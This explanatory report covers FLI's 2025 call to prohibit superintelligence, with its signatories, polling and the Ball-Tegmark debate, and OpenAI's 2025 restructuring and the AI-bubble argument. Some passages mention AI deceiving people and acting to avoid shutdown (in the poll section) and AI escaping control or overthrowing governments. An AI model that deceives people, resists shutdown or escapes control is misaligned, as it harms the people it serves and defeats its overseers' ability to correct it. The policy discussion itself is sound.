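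In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Silicon Valley ignored it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but it asked for no particular policy. The 2025 statement falls between the two because it calls for a prohibition but sets no date and does not restrict existing systems.

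### Who signed

More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the statement at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had gathered these names beforehand and then let anyone sign, so the later totals mostly count members of the public. The statement had over 15,000 signatures by the evening of the launch and over 50,000 about a week later, when the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. By around the end of October it had almost 65,000, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In July 2026 the total stood at 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by Ekō. About nine in ten of those signatures had therefore come in the first fortnight.

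The invited signatories are better evidence of expert and political opinion than the total number of signatures. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI. FLI counted five Nobel laureates among them at first, and eight within days. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, signed. Other signatories included Prince Harry, former Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen and a papal adviser on AI.

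The signatories had different fears. Tegmark, who had spoken to many of them, said that Mullen saw loss of control over AI as a national security threat, whoever or whatever ended up in charge. Bannon worried that workers would depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. The range of signatories is good evidence of broad unease, but they might not agree on when to lift the prohibition.

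No head of a leading AI company signed. Futurism listed Altman, Amodei, Sacks and Musk among the missing names, though Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter. Altman and Amodei had publicly accepted that the danger was serious when they signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Particle News reported that one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, signed the new statement, and FLI later counted researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

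### The poll

Alongside the statement, FLI published a poll of 2,000 American adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first received a description of "superhuman AI" as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and included the claim that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

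Sixty-four per cent of respondents said such AI should either never be developed or be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe, with 30% choosing never. Another 16% accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

The 64% figure is a fair summary, although nearly half of that group would never lift the prohibition. Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" is much less fair. It appears to rest on the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible", which the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) equates with the status quo. The 95% would then include people who were unsure and people content to leave development to normal business processes, though the latter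 option arguably describes the status quo better.

A poll like this records people's reactions to an idea they have just heard explained, so it can't show how firmly they hold the view or what they would give up for it. Respondents could also back several approaches at once. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support and an immediate pause had 64%, yet regulating AI like ordinary software was also more popular than the pause.

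FLI also emphasised that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Among the top scorers on a quiz about current AI, 72% gave the cautious answers on superhuman AI, against 49% of the lowest scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the quiz partly measured whether they had heard the warnings. Adults who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

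In a later survey, voters supported FLI's basic idea in isolation, but most preferred strict rules to a ban when they could choose between them. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, to last until research proves them safe. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. That ban was broader than FLI's, since most systems more powerful than today's would not be superintelligent. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

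### Objections and replies

Dean Ball made the most detailed case against the statement. He had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, then moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He wrote on X that the statement was counterproductive and that people would be far less happy to sign any concrete version of it. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who had sided with Sacks against Anthropic, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd because Krishnan had also said he did not expect even human-level AI soon. Mowshowitz argued that if Krishnan was right, a reasonable prohibition would barely affect AI development for years.

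Ball later debated Tegmark on a podcast, Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball said that a ban would require a law defining superintelligence, and that any definition would probably cover systems people want. He imagined an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up AI research and is a better lawyer and programmer than anyone alive. He expected something like it by about 2030, and he didn't expect it to pose the dangers Tegmark feared.

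Tegmark replied that the vagueness was deliberate. He had written on X that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had settled what "child" or "labour" meant, and that the details followed once there was political will. The blogger Scott Alexander likewise defended broad statements of values as a step towards specific plans. Ball partly accepted this. He told Alexander that he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", but that the "until proven safe" condition worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who assumed the drafters had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

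Ball worried that researchers cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. They would have to build "at least big parts of it" and test them under constraints, which a prohibition might forbid. In response, Tegmark proposed treating AI like medicines or nuclear reactors. A reactor company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it starts building, and an AI company would likewise have to persuade independent experts that its system would stay under control.

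The comparison with nuclear reactors supports Tegmark's principle but is less help in applying it. Reactor engineers can base their calculation on well-understood physics and tested components, but AI researchers have nothing comparable yet. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. Until then, somebody would still have to decide which experiments to allow.

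Ball also noticed that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system rather than a prohibition on superintelligence. He feared that a licensing body would start by guarding against catastrophes and end up blocking useful models because they threatened jobs. Tegmark said he would happily start with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a new system will not overthrow the US government. That requirement would be much narrower than the statement, which calls for public buy-in and so lets people withhold consent for any reason, including their jobs.

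Ball worried most about tyranny. He said that allowing only an approved group to do the research would create a monopoly, or perhaps a "global governmental cartel of some kind". A commentator called Simeon replied on X that governments already ban dangerous technologies without centralising power in this way. Tegmark mentioned the opposite fear, common among signatories on the left, that an unregulated race would give enormous power to a few people in San Francisco.

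Critics also expected rivals to keep developing superintelligence despite a ban. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* called the proposed ban "laughable" because investors want returns and no Western leader will risk losing an arms race. Tegmark thinks this confuses two races. He argues that countries can win the race for economic and military dominance with AI tools they control, but that a race to release something uncontrollable would be suicidal for China's Communist Party as well. He supported this with Musk's account of warning Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running their country. The argument about incentives is reasonable, but a second-hand account of one meeting is weak evidence of what China would do.

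The dispute reflected very different estimates of the risk. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%, whereas Tegmark put the chance of humanity losing control at above 90% if governments did nothing. These estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether almost any new regulator would be worth the expense.

### Plans for a prohibition, and the response in 2026

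Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, wrote the kind of detailed plan that Ball had asked for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites FLI's statement and describes how a prohibition could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train AI, measured in FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). The coalition would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Because better algorithms can make up for less computation, the coalition would also restrict some AI research.

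These limits are far stricter than Mowshowitz's reading of the statement. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as much computation as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set that limit low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. People could go on using existing models, but developers would have to stop training more powerful ones immediately. As Ball predicted of a real ban, this plan would catch much more than superintelligence.

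Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so they want both governments involved from the start. They acknowledge that their plan has costs, including lost benefits from AI, the end of America's lead and some risk of authoritarian abuse. The proposed agreement would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council, so it doesn't remove Ball's concern about concentrated power. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

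In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, suggested delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Also that year, YouTube creators backed Team Human's pledge *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, which calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). It does not call for a slowdown or a prohibition. Amodei signed it, as did Jack Clark, whose essay the previous October had urged companies to listen to the public, and Ball, who by then worked at OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies, Notebookcheck reported.

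By December 2026, no government had adopted FLI's demand. In September, world leaders at the United Nations had called for pacing and coordination in AI development. Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls in *Statement*, FLI's response to the speeches, but wrote that the urgency of the situation "requires practical solutions".

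## OpenAI's restructuring and the argument over an AI bubble

On 28 October 2025, six days after the Statement on Superintelligence, OpenAI completed the restructuring that several of the groups it subpoenaed had opposed. Its founding nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

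On a call that day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would most likely go public because it needed so much capital. He put its financial obligations over the next few years at $1.4 trillion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. People on X were soon arguing about what the charity had given up and who would pay the $1.4 trillion.

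### Who owns and controls OpenAI

The Foundation holds 26% of the new company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At a valuation of $500 billion, these stakes were worth $130 billion, $135 billion and $235 billion. Each percentage shrinks when the company sells new shares. Microsoft would have held 32.5% without the latest funding rounds, according to OpenAI's (2025) announcement of a new agreement between the two companies.

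The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares, but only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would value OpenAI at over $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI called the extra equity "significant" but did not give the number of shares.

The restructuring also removed the limit on investors' returns. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors could previously receive up to 100 times their original stake, with any profit beyond that going to the nonprofit. Investors, employees and the Foundation now all own ordinary shares.

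The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, could have challenged the plan because they supervise charities. They agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. Above all, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

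The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is a member of the nonprofit's board but only an observer on the company's board.

In a separate agreement, the California Attorney General (2025) obtained annual public reports, regular meetings with directors and executives, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission. The nonprofit keeps its powers only while it holds a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give up those shares.

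### What the critics said the public had lost

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the conversion, published the most careful assessment. Its signatories included staff of Encode and LASST, both of which OpenAI had subpoenaed. The coalition's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the company's first plan, from December 2024. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have run charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education, with no more say over the business than any other minority shareholder.

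| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the business | None | Appoints directors and can block releases on safety grounds |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2% as reported in 2023, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19%, based on press reports | 26%, plus the warrant |

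Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen thought the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim about the evidence is too strong, since the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023. But Altman was back within days and directors who had voted against him lost their seats, which supports Weissman's broader point.

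The same people sit on both boards, apart from Kolter and one more director who must leave the company's board within a year. Not For Private Gain argued that the nonprofit's power to appoint directors will mean little if the shared directors come to feel loyal mainly to the company. The coalition also found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Several news reports had implied that only the nonprofit could remove directors.

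Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, was more hopeful. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, he said the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the safety committee, though much would depend on who served on it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest". Her coalition had wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. Blue Cross of California set the precedent in the 1990s, when it became a for-profit company and gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

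Critics disagreed more sharply with OpenAI about money. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, put the nonprofit's loss above $250 billion. He cited an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the old caps would have let investors collect about $272 billion in total. On that figure, if OpenAI eventually paid its owners $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the old rules, whereas a 26% stake would bring it $260 billion. If OpenAI paid out only $300 billion, the nonprofit would receive $78 billion under the new rules instead of $28 billion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement at a payout of around $370 billion. This calculation leaves out the warrant and the capital raised since the estimate, but it shows that the nonprofit gave up most of the money it would have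 received if OpenAI succeeded spectacularly.

OpenAI argued that the nonprofit gained from the exchange. Taylor (2025), the chair of its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation was now one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever and would grow richer as the company did. The Foundation planned to spend $25 billion on health and on "AI resilience", or technical defences against the risks of AI. The company had also long said that it could not raise enough capital under its old structure. thezvi replied that this might justify selling uncapped shares to new investors, but not lifting the caps for investors who had already accepted them.

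On X, the OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin joked that the company now had "the same greedy corporate structure" as Patagonia and Anthropic. Patagonia is a poor comparison, because a nonprofit holds 98% of the clothing company's shares.

The published figures are not enough to establish that the deal was "theft". Delaware hired its own financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal. California's agreement relies on OpenAI's representation that the terms were fair to the nonprofit. OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps or the warrant's formula, and Not For Private Gain said it could not fully judge the price without them. The coalition also worried that the warrant rewards rapid growth, when the nonprofit may need to slow the company down. Even thezvi was "reasonably happy" with what the attorneys general had obtained on control.

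Before the deal, OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a letter that its opponents' legal arguments would "collapse under a fair account of the facts". Musk's lawsuit might have tested this claim. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on 18 May 2026 a jury took two hours to find that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

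### Gerstner, Friar, Sacks and Altman on who would pay

On his podcast a few days after the restructuring, Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI, asked Altman how a company with $13 billion in revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman said revenue was well above that and offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI, The 'Bailout,' and The Likely Path Forward*, wrote that the reply might have been good-natured ribbing, but the clip spread quickly on X. Gerstner had compared one year's revenue with commitments that Altman later said covered about eight years. They average $175 billion a year, more than 13 times the revenue Gerstner mentioned.

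On 5 November Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that people were not showing enough "exuberance" about AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025). Asked how OpenAI would finance its chips, she listed banks, private equity and perhaps government, which could provide "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar replied "Exactly", according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm in suggesting federal government “backstop” or “guarantee* (2025). She added that nothing was in the works.

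A backstop is a government promise to cover a loan if the borrower can't pay. Friar said it would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against the same chips. For example, a company buying $10 billion of chips without a guarantee might borrow $6 billion at 10% interest and raise the other $4 billion from investors. With a guarantee, it might borrow $9 billion at 5%. Its yearly interest would fall from $600 million to $450 million, and its investors would risk only $1 billion. If the company then failed and the chips sold for $3 billion, the government would owe the lenders the remaining $6 billion.

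Late that evening Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point" (quoted in Quartz, *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*). It is hard to believe the word was a slip of the tongue, because the transcript shows that she explained how a guarantee works and then confirmed that she meant a federal one. The transcript does support her narrower point that OpenAI had no such deal under way.

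Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, posted that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the administration wanted to make permitting and power generation easier, according to Gizmodo's *Why Is the AI Czar Already Saying OpenAI Won’t Get a Bailout?*. On 7 November, unnamed officials repeated that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

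Altman gave the fullest reply in a post on 6 November. He wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and that if it made mistakes it couldn't fix, it should fail. He expected its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times 12) to pass $20 billion by the end of the year. According to CIOL's (2025) summary of the post, he expected more revenue to come from business customers, consumer devices, robotics and the sale of computing power.

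Altman also distinguished between kinds of government support that people on X had been treating as the same. He rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, which would protect the company's lenders, and said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for semiconductor factories in the United States. Those would go to chip manufacturers and give the country a domestic supply of chips. OpenAI would still benefit as a large buyer of chips, and The Decoder (2025) argued that such guarantees would shift financial risk onto the public.

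Government insurance against catastrophe is a separate matter, because it would do nothing for OpenAI's creditors. Altman thought only a government could deal with something like a national cyberattack carried out with AI. But he had added to the confusion in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, released on the day of Friar's remark. He predicted that the government would end up as "the insurer of last resort" because of AI's economic impact, which listeners could reasonably take to mean a financial rescue.

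On 27 October Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the White House to help extend a 35% tax credit to AI data centres, server makers and parts of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the existing credit covers chip factories and the plants that make their equipment. At that rate, a company that spent $10 billion on a qualifying data centre would get $3.5 billion back. The request does not contradict Altman's denial, because a tax credit is not a loan guarantee, but OpenAI was asking taxpayers to share the cost of data centres ten days before he posted it.

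In a letter of 18 November published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks and another White House official for assurances that the administration would not use public money to prop up AI companies. In January she wrote to Altman that OpenAI seemed to be "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay for failure (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026).

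### Was it a bubble?

People who called the AI boom a bubble meant that share prices and spending had risen far beyond what the technology was likely to earn. They cited the gap that Gerstner had pointed out and also made two accounting arguments.

One argument that AI is a bubble concerns suppliers that invest in their own customers. OpenAI had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia had announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with Nvidia's chips. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales and $7 billion in gross profit, but it has $3 billion less cash than before and holds shares in its customer that it bought for $10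 billion. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both the value of those shares and its future sales to that customer. Warren warned Altman that such "circular spending arrangements" might endanger the wider economy.

Nvidia answered the charge in a memo to analysts that November, saying that its investments were small compared with its revenue and that the companies it backed raised most of their money from others. This is a good defense of Nvidia's own accounts, but it is less informative about OpenAI, whose ability to pay all its suppliers depended on revenue it did not yet have.

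The other argument is about depreciation, the practice of spreading the cost of equipment over the years it is expected to last. A cloud company that buys $12 billion of chips records a cost of $2 billion a year if it writes them off over six years, or $4 billion a year if it writes them off over three. If the chips bring in $5 billion a year before this cost, annual profit is $3 billion on the longer schedule and $1 billion on the shorter one, although the company has spent the same cash. If the chips become worthless after three years, the company on the longer schedule must record the remaining $6 billion as a loss at once.

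Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued on X on 10 November that the big cloud companies were depreciating their chips over too many years, given that Nvidia brings out better ones every two or three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in the same memo that its customers write chips off over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips released in 2020 were still in heavy use.

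Nvidia and Burry both had money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares. Heavy use shows that the old chips still work and are in demand, which is evidence against a useful life of only two or three years. But a chip can stay in heavy use while its rental price collapses, so Nvidia would have needed to show how much revenue the old chips were bringing in.

People who argued that AI was not in a bubble pointed first to demand. Altman wrote that OpenAI was already limiting customers' use of its products and delaying new features because it lacked computing power. Data centres take years to build, so a company that waits until it has the revenue will be short of capacity for years. He thought having too little computing power was a more likely and more serious risk than having too much. He also expected OpenAI's revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Going from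 $20 billion to $200 billion in five years would require growth of about 58% a year, which is very fast for a company of that size but slower than OpenAI had been growing.

The largest builders of data centres could also pay for much of the work with profits from established businesses, which few of the failed internet companies of 2000 had. A bad investment need not cause a wider crisis. Albergotti (2025) argued in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is "too big to fail", since failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. That argument is stronger for shareholders' money than for borrowed money, because lenders who lose money on one data centre may stop financing others.

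Excess demand is only limited evidence against a bubble, because customers may want a product that sells for less than it costs to provide. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited OpenAI's $13.5 billion loss in the first half of 2025, although a large part of it was a non-cash accounting charge.

In December investors sold off shares in some of the companies that depended on this spending. Shares in Oracle, which was borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, fell about 11% on 11 December after it raised its spending plans. Shares in Broadcom, which was designing chips with OpenAI, fell by a similar amount the next day. By mid-December Oracle's shares were more than 40% below their September peak.

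OpenAI had no trouble raising money. By May 2026 it was valued at $852 billion, about 70% more than at the restructuring, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, OPB reported. Part of the increase was the new money investors had put in. But the company had also scaled back its spending plans. CNBC reported in February that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. That total covers a shorter period than Altman's eight years, so the two are not directly comparable, but it gave investors a smaller and more definite number to compare with revenue.
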